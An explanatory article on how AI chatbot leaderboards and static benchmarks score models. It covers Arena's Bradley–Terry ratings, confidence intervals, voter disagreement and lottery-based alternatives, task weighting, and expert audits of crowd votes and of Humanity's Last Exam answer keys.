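# Human preference arenas and static benchmarks: what each measures, and who the voters are

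## How arenas and static benchmarks score a model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use two main kinds of ranking to choose between them or to track how fast they are improving. A static benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, marked with an answer key, a test program or a set rubric, and reports the score as a percentage. An arena is a website where members of the public type in whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models.

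Anyone who relies on an arena or a static benchmark needs to know whether repeating it would give the same result, how easily a developer could inflate a score, which tasks it leaves out, and whether models that rank higher also do better in real work. An arena's ranking also depends on who votes, so its users need to know who the voters are and whether other people would rank the models differently.

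The largest arena started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It is now a company whose customers include AI developers. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes since the previous May. In June 2026, the chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave an all-time total of more than 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*, alongside 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly visitors. There was roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The totals cover images, video, web search and code as well as text. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes over 427 models, and Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first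 with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

### Where the questions come from and what counts as a good answer

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the platform's method, sorts tests of language models by where their questions come from and how the answers are marked. The questions can be a fixed set or a live stream of new ones. The marking can use ground truth, an answer that someone has established as correct in advance, or preference, a judgement that one answer is better than another.

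Most benchmarks have fixed questions and ground-truth answers, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects, and GSM-8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval also have fixed questions but no simple answer key, so a language model judges the answers in place of a human reader. Programming contests such as Codeforces are live, with new problems every week, but still have ground truth in the form of test cases. Arena is also live, but it scores answers by human preference.

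The two properties carry different risks. Fixed questions risk contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, however the answers are scored. Scoring by preference risks favoring long or attractively formatted answers, even if every voter uses the same fixed prompts. Chiang and colleagues credit static ground-truth tests with being cheap and reproducible, but object that the questions are closed-ended, that test sets become contaminated over time, and that many complex tasks have no true answer anyone can establish. Live arenas don't receive only new prompts, either. LMArena reported in June 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh.

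### From a question to a percentage

A problem in the style of GSM-8K might be to find how many rolls a baker has left after filling 14 trays with 6 rolls each and selling 59. The answer in the key is 25. A testing program sends the model the problem in a standard prompt, with an instruction to give the answer on the last line. The model writes some working and ends with "25". The program extracts that number, compares it with the key and records a 1. It would record a 0 for any other number. The model's score is the share of problems in the whole set that received a 1.

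The program checks only the model's answer, so a correct number reached through faulty steps gets full credit. It also gives no credit for a correct number outside the part of the response it searches. Other benchmarks differ mainly in how they check the answer. On a multiple-choice exam, the program compares the model's letter with the correct one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it runs the model's code against test cases and records a 1 if the code passes them all.

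Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right, or 80%. Those 500 are a sample of the similar questions the test's makers could have written, and a different 500 would have given a slightly different score. For a proportion p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of plus or minus 3.5 points, so the score is compatible with a long-run rate from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it would take 2,000 questions.

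A second model scores 83% on the same 500 questions, 3 points above the first. Because both models answered the same questions, only those that exactly one of them got right help show which is better. If the second model alone was right on 25 questions and the first alone on 10, the margin of error on the lead is about 2.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin would be about 4.8 points, and chance could easily explain the lead. This is an advantage of fixed questions over arenas, where two models get identical prompts only when they are matched against each other.

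### From a battle to a rating

In an arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. A visitor to Arena types a prompt, such as a request for a polite letter to a landlord. The site picks two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each such comparison is called a battle.

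Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because they saw no practical way to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme. Voters pick the better of two answers, on any grounds they like, without having to rate how good each one is. In the data up to January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so at least about 70% of conversations consisted of a single prompt and one pair of answers.

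The platform filters votes out of its ratings when the conversation contains the name of a model or its maker, since a voter who knows who made which answer is no longer voting blind. Visitors can also choose models by name and compare them, but LMArena said in 2025 that these votes do not count towards any leaderboard.

What turns the remaining votes into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model a single number for its strength. If A has strength α and B has strength β, then

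P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning, and that chance depends only on the difference between their strengths. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The early site used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so depends on the order of the games. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes at once, which they considered better for statistical estimation.

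The published numbers still look like chess ratings, because the site rescales them. Multiplying every strength by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding the same constant to each gives ratings a and b for which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The table below applies this formula to four leads. Its last column shows how many battles between the two models, excluding ties, are needed for a lead of that size to exceed the 95% margin of error.

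| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins | Battles needed to tell it from an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | about 9,500 |
| 20 | 53% | about 1,160 |
| 50 | 57% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64% | about 50 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 therefore corresponds to winning 51 battles in 100 against the runner-up. In practice the fit needs fewer direct battles between two models than the table suggests, because it also uses each model's battles with all the others. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the time, even if A and C have never met. Real votes don't have to follow that pattern. The ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every model would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 shows only how a model compares with the others on the list, not whether its answers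 were good.

How often each pair of models meets affects the fitted scores. The 2024 design showed some pairs more often than others to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, and by 2025 LMArena was giving extra battles to new models and to those with the most votes in their favour. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would pick that pair, so that frequent pairings don't dominate. If one pairing is ten times as likely as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. LMArena has since published the code that computes its leaderboards, which includes a reweighting step for models with fewer battles.

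The gap between two models' scores also depends partly on how the arena treats ties, the votes of people who saw no difference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which a draw adjusts both models' ratings just as a win does. A tie usually counts as half a win for each model, which brings unequal ratings closer together. Arena also offers a version of its text leaderboard without ties, which removes about a quarter of the votes for the leading models. With ties, the top model has 1,526 points and the fourth has 1,507. Without them, the figures are 1,550 and 1,526. The order at the top stays the same, but the gap between these two models grows from 19 points to 24.

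### Why several models can share a rank

A rating is an estimate, so the leaderboard shows a confidence interval beside it. In one snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, a Google model ranked first at 1526±10, from 4,273 votes, and another Google model ranked second at 1522±5, from 20,779 votes. A Meta model was third at 1511±6 and an Anthropic model fourth at 1507±6. The second model had about five times as many votes as the first, and its interval was half as wide. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of votes, just as a benchmark score's interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions.

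Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The Meta model's interval reaches 1,517. The two Google intervals begin at 1,516 and 1,517, so neither lies wholly above it, and all three models share first place. The Anthropic model's interval ends at 1,513, below both Google intervals, so it ties for third with the next four models on the list, and no model ranks second. The rule is deliberately lenient. If the intervals are all valid together, the chance that any model receives a worse rank than it deserves is small and set in advance.

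In November 2025 Arena stopped printing shared ranks. Each model now has its own rank, in order of rating, and a neighbouring "rank spread" column shows ties by giving the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. The best rank follows the old rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. In the snapshot, the leader's spread is 1 to 3 and the fourth model's is 3 to 10. A reader who looks only at the rank column now sees a sole winner where the old rule would have given a three-way tie.

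Two models' ratings can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their intervals overlap. The Meta model trails the leader by 15 points, and their intervals overlap. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so a direct test would separate them. Shared ranks are therefore cautious, and a comparison of two particular models should test the difference itself.

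### Reliability, validity and coverage

All the margins so far concern reliability, the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. More questions or votes improve reliability, but they don't by themselves improve validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure.

It is easy to build a measure that has the one without the other. Rank models by the average number of words in their answers. Over a few thousand prompts the order would hardly change from one run to the next, and the confidence intervals would be tiny. As a ranking of how helpful the models are, it would be close to worthless. (The example is less remote than it looks. Length can sway voters, and Arena computes "style-controlled" ratings to adjust for it.)

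Whether a score is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. LMArena has described its leaderboard as showing "which AI models people genuinely prefer", while the heading over the text leaderboard in November 2026 was "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Blind votes are direct evidence of what the people who voted preferred. Using them to show what people in general prefer assumes that the voters resemble everyone else, and using them to show which model is "best" assumes that voters can recognise a better answer. Static benchmarks also rely on assumptions like these. A high score on a law exam is direct evidence that a model can pass law exams, but only indirect evidence that it would give a client sound advice.

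Coverage is how widely a measurement samples the tasks people use models for. A benchmark of 500 arithmetic problems covers very little, however precise its score, though its makers can list exactly what is in it. An arena covers whatever its visitors type, a far broader range that nobody controls. Conversations in Chatbot Arena's first nine months spanned more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English, so an overall rating from those votes mostly measured answers in English. Another 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%.

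## What the mathematics of combining votes and tasks allows

An arena combines votes from people who want different things into one score per model. A benchmark with many tasks does the same with results from tasks that favour different models. What the score measures depends on how the formula combines conflicting votes or results. Election theorists have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, and many of their findings apply to models as well as candidates.

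### What a single strength number assumes

The Bradley–Terry method scores every model on one scale, so how often A beats B and B beats C determines how often A should beat C. Any method that gives each model a single score makes at least a weaker assumption, called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this assumption, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time (Toyoda, 2026, *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*). A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time, violates it.

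Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all three majorities.

### What a rating means when voters disagree

A computer will still fit strengths to votes like these. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models counts equally, a higher strength therefore means a higher average win rate against the rest of the list. Chiang and colleagues chose their weights so that every pair counts equally. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes the result, for mixed voters and contexts, as close to a Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Majority rule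 can put the models in a different order.

So even when its assumption fails, the rating summarises an average over the voters, prompts and opponents the arena sampled. The weighting evens out how much each pair of models counts, but voters and prompts still count in proportion to their number of votes.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with an example in which English-speaking and Spanish-speaking voters compare three models. Each entry below is a margin, calculated as a model's wins minus its losses against an opponent, divided by the number of battles between them. A margin of 0.6 means the model wins 80% of the time, and −0.6 means it wins 20%.

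| | English: vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | Spanish: vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Model 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

English voters prefer Model 1 to both rivals. Spanish voters form a cycle: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Now pool the votes, with a share α from English voters. Both groups agree that 1 beats 2 and that 2 beats 3, so those margins stay at 0.6 whatever the mix. They disagree about 1 and 3, where the pooled margin is

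0.6α − 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6(2α − 1)

This is positive only if α is more than one half. Model 1 beats Model 3 if English voters are the majority and loses if they aren't, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

The table below converts the margins into win rates for two mixes. The last column gives the win rates that a Bradley–Terry fit to the second mix would predict if every pair had the same number of battles.

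| Battle | 60% English voters | 40% English voters | Bradley–Terry fit, 40% English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 beats Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Model 2 beats Model 3 | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Model 1 beats Model 3 | 56% | 44% | 66% |

With 40% English voters, the pooled votes form a cycle, but the fitted ratings don't show it. They rank Model 1 first, Model 2 fifty-seven points behind and Model 3 another fifty-seven points behind that, even though Model 3 beats Model 1 in 56% of their battles. The fit gives this order for every mix that includes any English voters, because Model 1 always has the best average record. Whether Model 1 should rank first depends on whether "best" means having the best average record or beating each rival in a majority of battles, and the votes can't determine which definition to use.

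### Maximal and robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues start from an older alternative, the maximal lottery, which drops the assumption of a single order. It uses the table of pooled margins to assign each model a probability of being drawn, so that no model beats the randomly drawn one more than half the time on average. At least one such lottery always exists.

When one model beats every rival, the lottery puts all its weight on that model, as it does on Model 1 with 60% English voters. With 40% English voters, each model loses to another, and the probabilities are 5/11 for Model 1, 1/11 for Model 2 and 5/11 for Model 3. Against an opponent who picks Model 1, for instance, the gain from Model 3 (5/11 × 0.12) cancels the loss from Model 2 (1/11 × 0.6). Nobody has to draw lots to use the result, because the models with a positive probability form a top group, which the method leaves unranked.

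Khalaf and colleagues are concerned about how abruptly this group can change. With 51% English voters, Model 1 has all the weight, but with 49% it has just under half, and Model 3 has the same share. This shift of two percentage points in an arena's mix of visitors would change the set of winners it reports.

Their robust lottery keeps the groups apart instead of pooling them. It looks for the probabilities that make the worst result as good as possible, over every opponent and every mix of groups that the analyst considers plausible. If the mix can't vary, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. If any mix is plausible, the lottery has to hold up within each group separately. In the example, Model 1 alone would win only 20% of the time among Spanish voters against Model 3. Giving Model 1 a probability of two thirds and Model 2 one third raises the worst case to 40%:

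- English voters, against Model 1: 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 20% = 40%
- Spanish voters, against Model 3: 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%

No other mixture does better. The guarantee stays below 50% because the two groups want different things, which no choice of models can change.

Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to 37,109 votes that Arena had released from April to July 2025, covering 23 models. They split the votes by prompt language into 26,172 English, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, which allows for any mix of the four languages, spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

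Some of the disagreement between languages behind this result rests on very few votes. The pair with the most conflict was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. Votes on English prompts favoured Opus 4 and those in the other three languages favoured Gemini, but there were only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. With 17 votes, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points, and the largest reversals among 253 pairs will include some that are due to chance. Khalaf and colleagues' test on the 20% of votes they had set aside is better evidence. In that test, the robust lotteries still raised the win rate in the worst-served language and lowered it modestly in the best-served one. Their overall win rates also fell less between the votes used to choose them and the votes set aside. The drop was about 6 points for the ordinary lottery and about 2 for the most cautious robust one.

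Prompt language is also a poor guide to who is voting, because Polish and English prompts may differ in subject as well as in author. The same researchers therefore used votes on 15 models from HUMAINE, which records voters' traits. They split the votes by ethnic group and, separately, by political affiliation (Democrat, Republican, Independent and supporters of Britain's Labour Party). In both cases, protecting the worst-served group spread the weight over more models. On votes set aside in advance, it raised that group's win rate and slightly lowered the best-served group's. The political split partly separates Americans from Britons, so politics may not explain all of the difference between its groups.

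In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) propose a fairness standard for the top of a ranked list. A top ten meets it if no model outside the list is preferred to all ten by much more than a tenth of users. They found that Bradley–Terry rankings of Arena data can fail this standard, so a sizeable minority of users may find no model near the top that suits them. Their alternative method is guaranteed to meet the standard, but it needs more comparisons from each user as the list gets longer. Arena's first 243,329 conversations came from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each.

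### How near-copies distort a ranking

Developers often release several versions of one model. If one strength number per model described the votes exactly, the extra versions would not change other models' ratings. But when voters disagree, each extra version gives one kind of opponent more weight in the average that determines another model's rating, so that rating can change.

In the 60% English mix, Model 1 beats both rivals and has an average win rate of 68%, against 50% for Model 2. If two exact copies of Model 3 are added, Model 1 beats each of the three versions 56% of the time, and its average falls to 62%. Model 2 beats each of them 80% of the time, and its average rises to 65%. Model 2 then takes first place in the Bradley–Terry ranking, even though it loses 80% of its battles with Model 1 and no voter has changed their mind. A maximal lottery would still choose Model 1, because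 copies of a model can only split that model's probability. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the robust version has a similar protection, which also covers copies weaker than the original.

A developer could exploit this by choosing which models to enter. In experiments in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), strategic entries could lift a model by up to 15 places under an ordinary Borda count. A reweighted count cut the largest gain to 8 places. Adapting that count to Bradley–Terry ratings required sorting voters into groups. Dividing voters more finely tended to make the rankings less stable because each group had fewer votes.

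The formula also mispredicts battles between near-copies. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 to compare the results of direct battles with the strengths implied by all the votes. Based on their records against shared opponents, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of their battles, excluding ties, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 battles. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what the formula predicts, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave weaker evidence of the same effect.

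One explanation is that voters have only a few differences to judge when two answers are similar, so a small advantage decides the vote more often. Closely related models also tied more often, in 44% of battles between versions compared with 35% of battles between unrelated models.

About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for family ties had little effect on the leaderboard. It moved the average model by 2.2 rating points and none by more than 8. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions gave the new version's win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many there were. The correction changes how the formula treats votes between related models, but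 it doesn't remove the influence of which models entered the arena.

### Static benchmarks have to weight their tasks

An average over tasks has the same structure as an average over voters. Suppose Model A scores 90% on law questions and 60% on mathematics, and Model B scores 80% and 75%. B leads by 77.5% to 75% with equal weights, but A leads if law counts for more than 60% of the total. Equal weighting is also a choice, since it treats both subjects as equally important to the reader. If a benchmark pools its questions instead of averaging its tasks, the weights depend on how many questions of each kind it contains.

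Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by how often they beat one another. Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about elections, to the second kind. With three or more models, no rule can meet all four of these conditions: it produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of task rankings, it ranks one model above another whenever every task does, it doesn't let one task decide the whole ranking, and it keeps the order of two models unaffected by which others are on the list.

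They give an example with nine tasks:

- four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3
- three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1
- two tasks rank them 3, 1, 2

Across nine tasks, Models 1 and 2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie for first place. Adding a fourth model doesn't change how any task orders the first three. Model 2 beats the fourth model on all nine tasks, and Model 1 beats it on six. Model 2 now has 19 wins out of 27 and Model 1 has 16, so Model 2 ranks first.

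Averaging scores avoids this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the others' averages. But tasks on which scores vary widely then have more influence than tasks on which all the models score about the same. Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters by replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. Randomizing half the labels halves every gap between models on that task, which preserves their order but halves the task's weight in the average. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the combination of such changes that would reorder the overall ranking the most.

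The search could reverse fewer pairs of models on benchmarks with similar tasks. It could reverse 12% of all pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranged from common sense to mathematics. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the number of pairs it could reverse had a correlation of 0.96 with how much the tasks disagreed. The correlation was 0.61 for benchmarks that use only rankings, where the test was adding models. These are worst cases, and the search could randomise about 99% of a task's labels. When it had to leave at least half of them intact, it could still reverse 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It is hard to make a benchmark both stable and varied, because one whose tasks all agree is in effect a single task, and adding tasks that reveal something new makes the ranking depend more on their weights.

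Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of rankings, but real ones are more orderly. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied MMLU results for 23 models from HELM, a test suite that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. On formal logic, they found a cycle in which GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. But over many combinations of models and measures, majority rule gave a consistent order about 94% of the time, against 67% for random rankings. Rankings are fragile when the qualities they combine conflict. Majority rule always gave a consistent order with three measures of accuracy, but did so 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

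Duplicate questions distort an average just as duplicate models do. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that added as many as 1,000 nearly redundant prompts, chosen to skew the result, to comparisons judged by a language model. Elo ratings became steadily more distorted, while ratings based on the logic of maximal lotteries changed much less. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that repeating a task doesn't affect the results of Nash averaging, an earlier method of this type, so testers can include overlapping tasks without pruning them first.

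A static benchmark is easier to reweight than an arena because every model has answered every question. Anyone with the results for each task can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes. In an arena, visitors set the weights by the prompts they type. Analysts can reweight the votes afterwards only by recorded traits, and the result is still a single average.

### The case for Bradley–Terry

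The most practical argument for the Bradley–Terry formula is that it needs far fewer numbers than a table of direct results. Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026 had 427 models, which the formula describes with 426 numbers. A table would need one for each of 90,951 pairs. If the leaderboard's 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pair would get about 100, and each win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Most differences between leading models would be smaller than that. The formula avoids this problem because it uses every battle to estimate every rating.

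More flexible formulas have also gained little on real votes. Bakshi and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry with several formulas that use hundreds of extra numbers, including one that allows cycles. The more flexible formulas reduced average prediction error by at most about 0.02% on votes not used to fit them, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of models missing from the fitting data. If large cycles were common in Arena's pooled votes, the formula that allows them should have done better.

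Failing to detect a cycle doesn't prove that there are none. As Toyoda points out, it only shows that the evidence against transitivity is insufficient. He proposes a test that presumes a cycle exists unless the data rule it out. His version needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, which Arena doesn't have. Even if pooled votes passed such a test, that would be weak evidence about the groups within them. For example, the 60% English mix has no cycle, although the Spanish voters who supply the other 40% of its votes do.

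The confidence intervals also remain valid when the formula is wrong. The textbook method assumes that the formula's predicted win rates are true and calculates how much the votes should scatter around them. Chiang and colleagues use a "sandwich" estimate, which measures how much the votes actually scatter. With enough votes, the interval covers the best-fitting strengths even if no set of strengths fits exactly. These are the strengths that the estimates would approach with more votes from the same mix of voters and prompts. With 40% English voters, ten million votes would shrink the intervals to almost nothing, but Model 3 would still rank last despite winning most of its battles against the leader.

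## What experts find when they re-mark votes and test questions

A Bradley–Terry fit gives careless and careful votes equal weight, and a testing program can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. Subject experts can find such errors directly by marking the answers again. Few have done this for arena votes, but more have done it for static benchmarks, whose questions form a fixed list that anyone can work through.

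### The Berkeley check of crowd votes

To test the quality of Chatbot Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had experts re-mark 160 randomly chosen battles. Each battle compared GPT-4-Turbo with a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, saw the prompts and answers without the models' names, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

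| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Its win rate with expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Its win rate with expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The experts disagreed with each other in 10–20% of battles, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to prompts with no single correct answer. They estimated that voters agreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Overall, they considered the votes of decent quality.

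The agreement rates are weaker support for that conclusion than they look. GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents, so it was easy to agree with the experts. Excluding ties, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading either answer would have matched the experts in 82.5% to 89.4% of battles, more often than the real voters did in each of the four comparisons. The rates are therefore poor evidence of whether voters notice when the weaker model gives the better answer.

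The gap between voters and experts also varied with the opposing model. In battles against Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 points more often than they agreed with the voters, but in those against GPT-3.5-Turbo, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Each figure is based on at most 160 battles, which gives margins of error of 5 points or more, so some of this variation is probably chance.

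The win rates are more informative. Both experts gave GPT-4-Turbo more wins than the voters did, against both Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its win rate against Llama-2-13B was 81% among voters, equivalent to a lead of about 250 rating points, and averaged 88% among the experts, equivalent to about 350. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, its lead was about 200 points among voters and 315 among the experts. So the voters ranked the models in the same order as the experts but with smaller gaps, which would happen if some voters had picked answers at random.

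All three models are now obsolete, and they were much further apart than today's leaders. To confirm a lead as small as the top model's seven points in November 2026, experts would have to re-mark about 9,500 battles. At the Berkeley pace, that would take each expert 475 to 790 hours. The remaining errors in leading models' answers are probably also harder to spot. A graduate student with a search engine can check a date in five minutes, but perhaps not a legal argument or a long program.

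### Surge AI's re-marking of 500 votes

Surge AI was much harsher in a post attacking the leaderboard. It analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the winning answer placed one of Dorothy's lines from *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

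Surge AI has a commercial interest in the question. Public benchmarks help firms like it to sell research, data or evaluation products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analysis of Arena's business. The main text of Surge AI's post doesn't explain how the company chose the votes, who re-marked them or how it counted ties. Arena does not appear to have published a reply.

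Those details could greatly change the result. The sampling error on 52% of 500 votes is only about 4 points, but if the company picked votes that looked suspicious, the rate among ordinary votes could be far lower. Ties could also raise the rate, because an assessor who finds two answers equally good disagrees with every voter who chose one of them, although such votes do little harm if they split evenly. For both reasons, the figure isn't directly comparable with the 17–27% disagreement in the Berkeley check.

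If the 52% disagreement rate does hold for ordinary votes, carelessness alone can't explain it. When every battle has a winner, a voter who tosses a coin will disagree with an expert half the time. But if most votes were coin tosses, all models would have nearly the same rating, and voters in the Berkeley sample chose GPT-4-Turbo about four times in five. To disagree with experts that often, voters would have to be consistently rewarding something other than correctness. Surge AI believes they reward length, heavy formatting, emojis and a confident tone.

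Recent evidence on tone is thin. In *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, micjm (2026) took about 3,000 battles between AI agents, removed the agents' names and had a judge called Jev decide which final message was more condescending. A second round of judging covered confidence. Among 12 models, the more condescending ones tended to rank higher on the agents' leaderboard (correlation 0.57), but the more confident ones didn't. With so few models, the true correlation for condescension could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86, and the lack of a link for confidence is equally uncertain. Comparing models' average tone also can't show whether voters miss mistakes in confident answers, because that requires answers in which experts have already marked the errors.

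Voters might miss these errors, plausibly because they can judge an answer without using it, a distinction drawn by the blogger Goedecke. A person who only has to pick the better of two responses may fall for a polished one, whereas a person debugging a program soon learns whether the suggested fix works.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Static benchmarks depend less on the reader's taste, but people still have to write the answer key. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, 41% of them in mathematics, and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. A question went forward only if leading models failed to answer it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice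 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then judged whether it met the guidelines, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify the whole solution.

The difficulty filter favours questions with wrong keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Suppose that 4% of the attempts had a wrong key, and that no model ever gave the wrong answer listed in the key. All 2,800 of those attempts would have passed, making up 22% of the questions that reached human reviewers.

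In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, a synthetic element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may be neither a gas nor noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

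The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disputed about 18% of them. Much of the difference came from how disputes were counted, since the rate rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The organisers defend the lower figure by pointing to cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or a basic concept, that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. They add that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

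They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the benchmark as a whole, with a margin of error of about 5 points for a sample of 200 questions. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault that turned up, and then repeated the exercise on another 200. The organisers, auditors and question authors discussed each suspected error until they reached a consensus. This let question authors correct mistaken reviewers, but it also gave a say to people with a stake in the outcome, since anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

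*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, later reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team accepted 668 (27%) unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The other 73% is not an error rate for the answer key, because the uncertain group includes questions the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle, and ten of the team's 19 kinds of defect concern the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

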